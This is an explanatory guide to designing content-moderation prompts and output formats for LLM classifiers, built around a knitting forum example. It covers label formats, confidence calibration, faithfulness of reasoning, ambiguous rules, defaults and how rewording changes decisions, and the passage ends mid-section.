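| Category | self-promotion | send the post to the moderator who handles that category | a second violation, if the format has room for only one |
| Set of rule IDs | R1, R3 | tell the member which rules she broke | a rule that the model cites but didn't use |
| Severity level | high | review the worst posts first | doubt about whether the post breaks any rule |
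| Stated confidence | "low" | send doubtful posts to a moderator | mistakes that the model labels "high" |
| Label with explanation | 1, "names her own shop" | check a decision when a member appeals | a plausible reason that had no influence on the label |

OpenAI recommends the binary label when speed matters more than knowing the reason. A set of rule IDs is the hardest output to get completely right, as the exact-set scores on SafePyramid showed.

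### Severity, confidence and action

Severity is how bad a violation would be, confidence is how likely it is that the post violates the policy, and action is what the service does about it. The forum might treat four posts like this:

| Post | Severity | Confidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unprompted discount at the poster's own shop | low | high | hide the post and send the member the rule |
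| A mention of a shop that may or may not be the poster's | low | low | leave it up |
| A request for members' passwords | high | high | remove it and suspend the account |
| A link to an unfamiliar site with a login page | high | low | hold it until a moderator has looked |

The first and last posts could both fall in the middle of a single scale from "fine" to "terrible", although the forum wants to handle them differently.

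### The labels in OpenAI's sample spam policy

The sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide mixes all three. It sorts content into four levels:

| Level | Wording of the heading | Typical content | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP0 | non-spam or "very low confidence signals" | useful or non-promotional messages | VALID |
| SP2 | "Medium Confidence" | unsolicited promotion without deception | INVALID |
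| SP3 | "Strong Confidence" | repeated posts, pyramid schemes | INVALID |
| SP4 | "Maximum Severity" | phishing, malware and other fraud | INVALID + ESCALATE |

The first three headings describe confidence and the last describes severity, but the content under them gets steadily worse. An advertisement for a Shopify course goes in SP2 even though it is clearly an advertisement. A team that takes SP2 to mean fairly high confidence will misinterpret its data.

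For unclear cases, the policy instructs the model to lower the severity by one level. The level below SP2 would be SP1, which doesn't exist. A model could return SP1 anyway, stay at SP2 or drop to SP0, which would change the post from INVALID to VALID. The instruction causes a worse problem at the top of the scale, where a message that might be phishing falls from SP4 to SP3 and loses the word "ESCALATE", so it doesn't get the human review it needs. Another line assigns all fraud to SP4, but the policy doesn't establish which line takes precedence.

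The policy also has two output formats. Its opening specifies VALID or INVALID, while a later section requires two codes, one for spam in the content (D) and one for a request to produce spam (R). A request for a sales message with ten links gets D-SP0 and R-SP2. The first code corresponds to VALID and the second to INVALID, and the policy has no rule for combining them. OpenAI's policy on dangerous activities also requires both a verdict and a code, but each item gets one code and each code has one verdict, so software can convert between them.

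OpenAI's guide gives no test results for the spam policy, so it doesn't show how often these faults change a label. Giving each quantity its own field easily fixes the faults. The Shopify advertisement is then a low-severity violation of the rule on unsolicited promotion. If a case is unclear, its confidence falls but its severity doesn't change.

### An output format for the knitting forum

The forum's moderators replace the single digit with a short JSON record, a text format that software can split into named fields:

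```
Return one JSON object and nothing else:

{"violation": 0 or 1,
 "rule_ids": [IDs of the violated rules; empty if none],
 "explanation": "one sentence quoting the relevant words of
                 the post; empty if there is no violation"}
```

The record for the discount in general chat would contain a 1, the ID R1 and a sentence quoting "Everything at Purl Lane is 20% off".

The forum's software, not the model, sets the severity, the confidence and the action. It looks up the severity in a table that the moderators have filled in, with one entry per rule. It measures confidence separately, by one of the methods below, and chooses the action from the two. The moderators can then become stricter or more lenient without editing the prompt. Mild and serious breaches of the same rule get the same severity, so if the difference matters, the moderators should split the rule.

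The software can also catch some bad records. It should reject any that report a violation without a rule ID, cite an ID that isn't in the prompt, or include a quotation that doesn't appear in the post.

OpenAI advises stating the output format near the top of the prompt and repeating it just before the examples. gpt-oss-safeguard also supports Structured Outputs, which forces a reply to fit a given format. OpenAI doesn't report whether forcing the format changes any labels. A plain instruction may be enough for a short record. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked several models for a verdict and a confidence score in JSON and could read all but 2 of 8,388 replies, though a readable reply can still contain the wrong label.

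### The names and order of the labels

Hu's models chose between "(A)", which meant flag the content, and "(B)", which meant leave it alone. In a second run, Hu exchanged the two letters, which shouldn't affect a model that reads its instructions. These are some of the results:

| Model and test set | False alarms before | False alarms after | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildGuard | 12% | 6% | 27% | 33% |
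| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% | 33% | 0% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% | 4% | 6% | 46% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% | 73% | 80% | 2% |

In 4 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, the main type of error reversed. These were small, older models that answered without reasoning first, so a current reasoning classifier may be more consistent. Label names matter too, as the codebook experiments with "LABEL_1" showed. The forum can test its own model by swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 throughout the prompt, including in the examples, and rerunning the golden set.

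### Reading a probability from the label

A language model chooses each token from a list of candidates with probabilities. At the point where the label goes, software can read the probabilities of "1" and "0" and rescale them to add up to one, much as Shieldstral does with "yes" and "no". Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe how a team at Meta turns this number into a decision:

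label = 1 if P(violation | policy, post) ≥ τ, otherwise 0

The team sets the threshold τ to reach a target such as 90% precision, using labelled data. A higher τ means fewer false alarms but more missed violations.

Reasoning makes this method less useful. By the time the model reaches the label, its reasoning has usually stated the verdict, so the label token only repeats it with a probability near 0 or 1. The software is then reading how certain the label is given that particular piece of reasoning. The forum wants to know how certain it is across all the reasoning the model might have written:

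P(label | policy, post) = Σ P(reasoning | policy, post) × P(label | reasoning, policy, post)

Liu and colleagues sampled several lines of reasoning and averaged the results, since nobody can list every possible line. Suppose four runs on a seller's reply give probabilities of violation of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.99. Each looks certain on its own, but the average is about 0.75, which correctly suggests that the case is arguable.

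On one of Meta's tasks, a single random sample raised recall at 90% precision by 3 points over a run without random sampling. Averaging four samples raised it by 5 points over the same baseline, so the averaging itself added only about 2. Averaging 32 samples did no better than averaging four, and four runs cost about four times as much as one.

A change to the output format helped far more on another task. After reasoning, the model wrote a first decision, answered some factual questions, such as whether the content contained a web address, and then wrote a final decision. Recall at 90% precision was 59% with this reflection step and 5% without it. The result comes from one private task, and Liu and colleagues give no margin of error. A forum that tries this step should place the factual questions before the final label, so the answers can affect it.

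### What polarised scores cost

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tested Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned as a safety classifier, with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy. But some services need very few false alarms, and when the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of safe items, recall was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning had pushed wrong answers to the same extreme scores as right ones, so no threshold could separate them.

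Suppose the forum gets 1,000 posts a day, 20 of which break a rule. At its average rates, the reasoning version would find about 15 of the 20 at the default threshold and wrongly flag about 150 other posts. At the strict threshold, it would wrongly flag about 10 but find only 3 of the 20. The forum's own numbers would differ, since these rates come from public safety datasets.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found the same pattern in GuardReasoner-VL, a classifier that reasons about text and images. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at 0 or 1. The scores from Na's own label-only classifier were more evenly spread. When the half of the cases with the least certain scores were set aside, the label-only classifier's error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

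Chegini and colleagues recovered much of the lost recall by combining scores from runs with and without reasoning. The guide to gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't describe a setting that turns reasoning off, so a service using the model would probably need a second, label-only classifier to combine scores this way.

### Why a stated confidence is a different quantity

OpenAI's sample record includes the field "confidence": "high". The model generates that word as text after it writes the verdict. The word doesn't have to match the probability of the label token, and the guide doesn't define what counts as high.

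Whether a confidence score is any good depends on two separate properties. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the labels with a confidence of 0.8 are right. It ranks errors well if wrong labels tend to get lower scores than right ones. Hu compared label-token probabilities with confidence that the models stated on a scale from 1 to 10. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and ranking error is the average error rate as the model takes on more cases, starting with those it is surest about. Lower is better for both:

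| Model | Calibration error, token | Calibration error, stated | Ranking error, token | Ranking error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 |

For all six general-purpose models, stated confidence was better calibrated, but token probability was better at ranking errors. Ranking matters more when a forum must choose which posts its moderators check. Chegini and colleagues also found that stated confidence worked much worse than token scores under a strict limit on false alarms, and that on several datasets using it caught no violations.

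Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Temperature scaling pulls extreme scores towards the middle using a single number T, which a team fits on labelled data:

new score = 1 / (1 + ((1 − score) / score)^(1/T))

The T for Gemma was about 6, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.68. Scaling reduced the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it doesn't change the order of the scores, so the forum would still send the same posts to its moderators.

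Accurate classifiers can also have unreliable confidence scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports this for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers in its comparison. Reasoning doesn't always make calibration worse. Hu found a calibration error of 0.109 for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version. Much of that gain probably came from more accurate labels, because the ordinary version flagged 85% of harmless content. None of these studies tested gpt-oss-safeguard. The forum can measure that model's confidence directly by running borderline posts several times and counting how often the label changes, although a model can also give the same wrong label every time.

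### Does asking for an explanation improve the label?

OpenAI's guide claims that gpt-oss-safeguard reasons more carefully when the prompt requires an explanation, and that this often catches details that simpler formats miss, but it offers no data. In OpenAI's sample record, the explanation comes after the verdict. A model generates text in order, so writing the explanation can't change the verdict. The request for an explanation could still affect the verdict, because the model reads it before it starts to reason and may reason more thoroughly as a result.

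By contrast, AWS's *Content moderation* guide for Amazon's Nova models recommends turning reasoning off to save time and asking for the verdict first, then the categories, then an explanation. AWS recommends explanations for transparency and doesn't claim that they improve the verdict.

In the closest controlled comparison, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trained one version of a 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model to write its reasoning before the label and another to write only the label, using the same data. The average F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. With T5, a smaller model, the reasoning version scored 7 points lower. These tests used standard harm categories, and Na suggests that reasoning might help with rules that have to be combined. SafePyramid's results support that suggestion, since more reasoning effort helped GPT-5.5 mainly on policies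 with exceptions and fictional frameworks.

Meta's experiments provide some evidence that better reasoning can produce better labels, at least during training. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct labels, its reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Adding a reward for reasoning that applied the policy correctly raised Qwen3 8B's F1 score from 0.49 to 0.61, although the margins of error overlapped. Adding a line to a prompt is a much weaker intervention than adding a training reward.

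The forum can test OpenAI's claim by running its golden set twice at the same reasoning effort, once with the full record and once without the explanation field. If the labels are no more accurate with explanations, the field may still be worth keeping to help moderators with appeals.

### Cited rules and invented ones

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually determined the label. Suppose the forum's model flags a seller's reply and cites R1. It may have applied the definition of self-promotion, or flagged the reply for sounding like an advertisement and then matched a rule to it. The record would be the same in both cases. ModerationBench's citation patterns can help find disputed passages of a policy, but they can't show which process produced the label.

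Deleting the rule is a better test. If the forum deletes R1 from the prompt and the model still flags the reply, R1 wasn't necessary for the decision. DynaGuard-8B usually failed the deletion test described earlier, so a citation from such a model would be weak evidence of why it flagged a reply.

The reasoning before the label may be no more faithful than the explanation after it. Na had GuardReasoner, a text classifier, write its reasoning again for the same inputs, and the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of them. Na takes this as a sign that the model decides first and justifies its decision afterwards, but reasoning that does determine the verdict could also usually reach the same one. Na found stronger evidence in the model's internal states, which already indicated the verdict near the start of the reasoning, with about the same confidence as at the end.

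By contrast, Chegini and colleagues found a safe input for which the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned, so the reasoning seems to have caused the mistake. Their averages show similar rises, but only for safe items that the model ended up flagging, and selecting those items favours rising scores. Together, the two results suggest that reasoning sometimes changes the verdict but often doesn't, and a moderator can't tell which has happened by reading the reasoning.

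The reasoning can also include rules that aren't in the policy. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning directly so that it stays useful for understanding how the model reaches its decisions. Training can cause the same problem. Some of Meta's models learned to write well-organised justifications for the expected label that had no basis in the policy. Their measured rate of factual errors could fall simply because they wrote less.

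On the forum, a member whose post is removed should get the text of R1 as the moderators wrote it, which the software can look up from the rule ID. The model's one-sentence explanation can go to the moderator handling the appeal, to show which words in the post need checking. If the reasoning mentions an allowance of one advertisement a month, the moderator should check that it is in the policy before telling anyone about it.

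## Ambiguous clauses and cases the policy does not settle

If the model's reasoning contains a rule that nobody wrote, the policy may have left a question open. This can happen in five ways, and each needs a different repair:

| Problem | Example on the knitting forum | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A word with two meanings | The forum bans posting whole patterns from books. A member posts a photo of a jumper with a cable pattern from a book. "Pattern" can mean the instructions or the design in the wool. | a definition: "A pattern is a set of written or charted instructions" |
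| A vague threshold | Marketplace advertisements must be "short". | a number or an observable test: at most 100 words |
| A gap in the rules | A member advertises her sister's shop in general chat. The definitions cover only the poster's own shop, and the moderators never discussed relatives. | a default rule for posts that no rule covers |
| A conflict between rules | One rule tells members who recommend a product to name any shop of theirs that sells it. R1 bans naming that shop. | a line stating which rule takes precedence |
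| A missing fact | A post praises Purl Lane, but the software didn't send the poster's profile. | more context |

The wrong repair makes the policy longer without deciding the case. For example, a better definition of "the poster's business" can't help if the model isn't given the poster's profile. To find the right repair, the moderators can ask what would get two colleagues who disagree about a post to choose the same label. If they would agree after seeing the profile, a fact is missing, but if they have all the facts and still read "pattern" differently, the word needs a definition.

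In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had models make part of this diagnosis by letting them answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". Cases labelled "inconclusive evidence" are missing facts, such as a video's transcript, and go to a senior reviewer. The reviewer can supply the missing evidence only if she can see more than the model could. Cases labelled "inconclusive definition" are ones that the guidelines omit or define inconsistently, and the team uses them to update the policy.

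### "Generally" and "usually"

OpenAI advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", which it associates with false positives and confusion, but it gives no test results. For example, the rule "Members should generally not post other people's contact details" implies that there are exceptions without listing them, so the model has to supply them from its prior.

Deleting "generally" from a rule can make it too rigid. "Members must not post other people's contact details" also bans posting a yarn shop's phone number, which is probably the kind of case the rule's author meant to allow. Before deleting the word, the moderators should write down the exceptions it was meant to cover, such as "Exception: contact details that a business publishes itself." If they can't think of any, they can safely delete the word. If they keep thinking of new ones, they can list the common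 exceptions and send unusual cases to a moderator.

Some of these words belong to descriptions, not rules. "Promotions usually state a price" gives the model a clue for recognizing promotions. Without "usually", the sentence reads like part of the definition, and a seller could avoid the rule by leaving out the price. The forum's definition of promotion works without this sentence, so the moderators can cut it.

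### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers call a precise test a rule ("one promotion in 30 days") and a broad one a standard ("no excessive promotion"). A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because its author has to decide cases in advance, but less work to apply. Suppose the forum would need ten hours to write a rule or one hour to write a standard, and a moderator would then need one minute per case under the rule or four under the standard. The rule saves three minutes per case, so it makes up for the nine extra hours after 180 cases. This favours writing a rule when cases are frequent and similar, and a standard when they are rare and varied.

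A rule gives the wrong result in cases its author didn't foresee, such as a seller who posts an enormous advertisement every 31 days, while a standard does so when the reader's judgement differs from the author's. Which is more accurate depends on which of these mistakes is more common. A classifier can apply either in seconds, so rules lose much of their speed advantage and accuracy matters more in choosing between them. When a classifier applies a standard, its judgement comes from its prior, which is a good reason to prefer rules for decisions that nobody will check.

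He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar view from the legal literature. They accept that standards can adapt better to an uncertain future, but argue that the value of standards depends on institutions that guard against misreading, such as appeal courts. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) likewise argues that content moderation needs deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's values as well as a policy prompt. Vague wording can also help people agree on a rule. Members who would argue for weeks about a numerical limit on promotion might all vote for "no excessive promotion", and a moderator who later adds a number reopens the argument.

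Large platforms already combine the two. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, companies write frontline policies as black-and-white codes because they mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion. These policies often include instructions on when to escalate a case to specialist teams, who know the platform's priorities and make a tiny fraction of the decisions. The forum can do the same by putting rules in the prompt and leaving the standard to the moderators who handle escalated posts.

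### Binocular Labeling step by step

Authors can easily miss an ambiguity in their own draft because they know what they meant. With Binocular Labeling, Chakrabarti and colleagues looked for such ambiguities in CoPE's training policies as follows:

1. A person writes the main policy.
2. A language model, in their case Claude 3 Opus, changes the wording as much as it can while keeping the meaning, format and length. A person tidies up the result.
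3. A labelling tool built on GPT-4 labels the same content under both versions.
4. The team sets aside all items with matching labels and reviews only the mismatches. For each one, they keep the label that follows the main policy more faithfully.
5. They use the mismatches and the tool's explanations to revise the main policy, then repeat the process from step 2 until the F1 between the two versions is above 0.9.

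Suppose the forum had tested a paraphrase of its first definition of promotion, replacing text that "names" the poster's business with text that "mentions" it. The classifier could label "I closed my shop today after ten years" 0 under the original and 1 under the paraphrase. The moderators would trace the mismatch to "names", the same unclear word they found when writing examples.

An F1 of 0.9 between two versions still leaves room for disagreement. If each version flags 100 of 1,000 posts, both flag 90 of the same posts and they disagree on 20 others. Those 20 are nearly one in five of the 110 posts that at least one version flags.

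### What matches and mismatches can hide

A mismatch doesn't prove that a clause is unclear, and a match doesn't prove that it is clear:

| Result | Another possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Labels differ | The paraphrase changed the meaning, for instance from "costs money" to "is valuable" | compare the two clauses by hand |
| Labels differ | The model is unstable | run the main policy twice |
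| Labels match | The model filled the same gap from its prior both times | try a model from another company |
| Labels match | The paraphrase kept the ambiguous word | look for important words that appear in both versions |

Matching labels can give false reassurance, which is the more serious problem because nobody reviews matches in step 4. The forum's original rule, "No excessive self-promotion", could be paraphrased as "Don't advertise yourself too much". A model with a firm idea of advertising might give every post the same label under both versions, even though the forum's members could read the rule in four ways. Even a second model may share the first one's idea of advertising.

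The procedure also uses the same tool to read both texts, so it can't show whether independent readers would agree. The forum can partly make up for this by also having a moderator review a random sample of matches. If the moderator checks 50 and finds no mistakes, the error rate among all matches is probably below about 6%.

### Measuring disagreement between readers

He and colleagues kept the text the same and varied the reader. They wrote 12 instructions for interpreting a rule, based on methods that American courts use. One calls for a narrow reading that stays close to the words, another for a broad reading that follows the rule's purpose. They then measured disagreement with entropy:

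D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of readers who give answer y. If all 12 readers agree, D is 0. An 11–1 split gives 0.41, an 8–4 split 0.92 and an even split 1.

In one experiment, five open models judged chatbot conversations under 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the five most disputed rules, the team then told all the models to use the same method of interpretation. This often reduced disagreement, but the methods that worked varied from rule to rule.

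Without such an instruction, the models tended to apply the broad reading when the narrow one would have led to the opposite verdict. A model might therefore flag the advertisement for a sister's shop even though the definitions don't cover it. The forum could add "Apply the definitions as written" to its prompt and test whether that helps.

A second experiment rewrote five rules automatically. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, received a rule along with conversations on which the readers had disagreed, and proposed ten new versions per round. The team kept the version with the least disagreement and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. They also tried training the small model with a reward for agreement and for making few changes. These are the selected revisions, in shortened form, with their average entropy on 5,000 new conversations:

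| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
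| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a ban. A chatbot's cake recipe doesn't oppose torture, so readers can disagree about whether it follows the original rule, but it clearly follows the revised one because it doesn't promote torture. Rewording duties as bans probably explains part of the improvement, and policy authors can use the same technique, but it also changes what the rule requires. Seven people checked the revisions for changes in meaning, and the team selected versions in which most of the seven saw no substantial shift.

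Low entropy doesn't mean the labels are right. A rule that every post violates would score a perfect 0, and He and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels match the rulemaker's intent. All 12 readers in the rewriting experiment were the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, with different instructions, so they may share the same prior assumptions. The team's stated goal was to reduce disagreement in the worst case, but the experiments minimized the average, which can fall while a few cases remain as disputed as before. A forum that rewrites a rule this way should check the new labels against its golden set.

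### Who bears the cost of a default

Some posts will remain unclear however well the moderators write, so the policy needs a default. Each default puts the cost of a mistake on different people:

| Default for unclear posts | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | members who see an unwanted advertisement or lose a password |
| Remove | a poster whose legitimate post disappears |
| Escalate and leave visible | moderators, and members who see a harmful post before the review |
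| Escalate and hide | moderators, and a poster who has to wait |

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives a simple way to compare these costs. If p is the chance that a post violates the policy, the expected costs are:

- leave up: cost of a missed violation × p
- remove: cost of a wrongful removal × (1 − p)
- escalate: cost of a review

Suppose a wrongful removal costs the forum 3 points and a review costs 0.5. A missed advertisement costs 1 point and a missed attempt to steal passwords costs 100. The cheapest actions are then:

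| Possible violation | Leave up | Escalate | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | p below 50% | p from 50% to 83% | p above 83% |
| Password theft | p below 0.5% | p from 0.5% to 83% | p above 83% |

At a 30% chance of a violation, the forum should leave the possible advertisement up but send the possible password theft to a moderator. A rule such as "If unclear, return 0" would treat both cases the same way. The calculation assumes that the moderator decides correctly. It also needs a reliable estimate of p, which a reasoning classifier may not provide.

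Yadav used the share of human raters who called a comment toxic as p, but warns that an even split may reflect a conflict of values instead of a 50% chance of a mistake. In a test on 142,658 comments, the confidence of one System One model was almost unrelated to how much the raters disagreed, with a rank correlation of −0.04. The model's uncertainty across six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was an insult or a threat, had a correlation of 0.60 with the raters' disagreement, though its advantage was much smaller in a comparison on 435 comments. The model's confidence was still the better guide to which automatic decisions would be harmful. A forum may therefore need one signal for choosing which posts to review and another for finding clauses that people dispute.

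A default can also cover gaps in a list of categories. The prompt that Majumdar and colleagues used for ModerationBench includes a catch-all label, to be used only as a last resort, for posts that need moderation but fit no other label. This handles a post that is clearly harmful in an unlisted way, but not one that may be harmless.

### How many reviews it takes to avoid an error

Bachar and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict when a language model's label is wrong, using its label probabilities, its stated confidence and its two "inconclusive" answers. For GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the published scores on about 900 test labels fit the counts in the first column below. The second column applies the same rates to a forum with 1,000 posts a day and 30 wrong labels:

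| | Test set | Forum, one day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 150 | 30 |
| Wrong labels sent for review | 105 | 21 |
| Right labels sent for review | 43 | 56 |
| Total reviews | 148 | 77 |
| Reviews per error avoided | 1.4 | 3.7 |

At two minutes each, 77 reviews would take the moderators about two and a half hours a day. Wrong labels are rarer on the forum than in the test set, so a larger share of the reviews goes to labels that were already right. Escalation is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more to the forum than the time spent on 3.7 reviews, which could easily be true for stolen passwords but not for a discount on wool.

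The paper reports a much larger benefit, a fall in cost from $127 when trusting every label to $38 with selective review. But its formula charges only for the errors that remain and then also subtracts the cost of the errors that reviewers catch, so it counts the benefit of each caught error twice. The team set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an error. On that scale, trusting every label costs 150. Selective review leaves 45 errors and adds 148 reviews:

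45 + 148 × 0.64 ≈ 140

The saving is then about 7%, even if the reviewers never make a mistake.

### Do models answer "unclear" when they should?

Letting the classifier answer "unclear" may not remove the need for a separate statistical model. The evidence suggests that models sometimes answer "unclear" when the policy settles the case, and sometimes give a definite answer when it doesn't.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they shouldn't answer definitively, such as maths problems missing necessary information. The models often answered anyway, and larger ones did hardly any better. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained correctly 24% less often on average than their ordinary counterparts. They often invented the missing information or gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A carefully written system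 prompt helped but didn't solve the problem.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that offering "Unknown" as an answer can make models abstain unnecessarily. When they added it to true/false logic questions that all had a correct answer, three models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, so the extra option itself seems to encourage abstention. On questions with four possible answers, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

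When the models had to answer the questions they had skipped, they got about 66% right. The paper treats this as a sign that they could have answered all along. But random guessing on true/false questions would get 50% right. If the models knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew only about a third of them:

0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66

Many of the abstentions may therefore have been reasonable.

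Neither study tested content moderation or gpt-oss-safeguard. In the moderation tests by Bachar and colleagues, models gave inconclusive answers for fewer than 5% of items. On the video dataset, they were wrong about 10% to 20% of the time, so at least half of their wrong answers must have been a yes or no. The forum therefore needs other protection against mistakes besides an "unclear" label.

It can still help moderators find the cause of a problem. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends that in hard cases the model should supply reasons to a human expert. The most useful reason for the forum is the fact or word that caused the doubt, so the moderators add this to the prompt and update the output format to match:

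```
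## IF THE POLICY DOES NOT SETTLE THE CASE
Apply the definitions as written.
If no rule covers the post, set "violation" to 0.
If a rule depends on a fact that the input lacks, set "violation"
to "missing_fact" and name the fact in "explanation".
If a word in a rule has two readings that lead to different
labels, set "violation" to "unclear_rule" and quote the word.
In the last two cases, put the rule's ID in "rule_ids".
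```

If the model returns "missing_fact", the software can look up the fact and run the model again. It sends posts marked "unclear_rule" to a moderator, who decides the case and notes the unclear word for the next policy revision. The software uses the rule ID to choose which default to apply in the meantime.

To test the new labels, the forum can take 40 replies from sellers and send each one twice, with and without the question it answers. Suppose the model returns "missing_fact" for 30 of the replies without the question and 12 of those with it. It has caught 75% of the real gaps, but if only 10 of the forum's 1,000 daily posts lack a fact, the same rates would produce about 8 useful warnings and nearly 300 needless ones. Having the software check that a reply's question is attached before it calls the model would take less compute and be more reliable.

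## How rewording and reformatting change decisions

By now the knitting forum's moderators have edited their prompt many times. They wanted some edits to change labels, such as the one that allowed links to free patterns, and others only to make the text easier to read. They can't tell whether an edit worked unless they decide in advance which labels it should change:

| Edit | Labels that should change |
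|---|---|
| "A post must not contain self-promotion" becomes "Self-promotion is not allowed" | none |
| The definitions become a bulleted list | none |
| The marketplace exception moves above the rule it modifies | none |
| The marketplace rule accepts a discount instead of a price | advertisements with a discount but no price |
| "Any shop" becomes "any business" in a definition | posts by members who have a business but no shop |

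The last edit looks like a synonym, but a knitting teacher may run a business without a shop, so it widens the rule.

### Flip rate and accuracy

The flip rate measures how well an edit of the first three kinds leaves the labels alone:

flip rate = items whose label differs between the two versions / all items

Comparing the accuracy of the two versions is no substitute. Suppose that each version labels 79 of 100 posts correctly. If both make the same 21 mistakes, every label matches. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 42 posts. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on about 33:

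2 × 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33

*LPG* tested how rule order affects Qwen3-4B's verdicts. When the model wrote out its reasoning, reordering the rules changed about one verdict in ten but hardly changed its accuracy.

The forum can measure a flip rate without knowing the correct labels. If a post gets a 0 under one version and a 1 under the other, one of those labels is wrong. If 10% of posts flip, the two versions' error rates add up to at least 10%, so at least one version is wrong on at least 5% of posts. A low flip rate is only weak evidence that the labels are correct, because a model whose output doesn't depend on the policy never flips.

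### The Spotify experiment

In February 2025, Palla and colleagues published an early test of this on real moderation data. Moderators at a large music platform had labelled 2,115 user requests describing a playlist. They used sixteen categories, and the published results cover six of them: harm, self-harm, hate, sexual content, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) and requests that violate nothing.

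GPT-4o-mini received a short instruction and a description of each category. It had to answer with the name of a category, without reasoning first. The team then rewrote the descriptions in five styles and averaged the accuracy of each over five runs:

| Style | What happened to the hate policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | protected traits and banned acts became bulleted lists | highest |
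| Concise | shorter phrases, such as "other marginalized traits" | 0.7897 |
| Punctuated | commas went missing or turned up in odd places | 0.7890 |
| Annotator-friendly | plain sentences for a human reader | in between |
| Verbose | the same content in longer sentences | lowest |

The concise and punctuated versions differed in overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.631). Yet their accuracy on individual categories differed, so they must have given some requests different labels. Palla and colleagues use the term predictive multiplicity for models or prompts that perform equally well overall but make different mistakes. They don't report a flip rate, which could fall anywhere in the wide range that two scores of 79% allow. Some of the disagreement may also be random, since the model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs.

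Accuracy also varied when the policy was in JSON, XML or YAML instead of plain text. Larger models were less sensitive to style, but even among the most capable ones, accuracy on hate was about five points higher with the annotator-friendly version than with the structured one. The two versions' average accuracy was nearly equal.

Not all of the rewrites kept the original meaning. The original hate policy covers requests that "incite" violence or hatred, while the annotator-friendly version covers any message that "encourages" them, which is arguably broader. Some of the changed labels may therefore have been correct under the new wording.

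In another test, the team added policy text in stages. The hate policy began as one sentence and ended with a list of banned acts. Average accuracy rose as the policy grew, but accuracy in individual categories went up and down. One possible reason is that the stages covered different things. In the hate policy, the second stage mentions slurs, the third mentions calls for violence instead, and only the last mentions both. Because the policy's coverage changed, the changed labels don't count as flips. These results don't conflict with the other test, because the verbose version added words without adding information, while the later stages mostly added information.

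The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the model is old and answered without reasoning. But it showed that an author can't choose between two wordings by average accuracy alone.

### Rewording compared with rerunning

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) separated the effect of wording from randomness. The study tested general-purpose models as judges of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each judge read a six-rule safety policy and a record of an agent's actions, then answered "safe" or "unsafe".

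The team first ran the same prompt three times at temperature 0, the setting that should make answers least random, and measured how often two runs disagreed. They call this rate jitter. They then ran rewritten policies and subtracted the jitter:

extra flips = flip rate after rewriting − flip rate between identical runs

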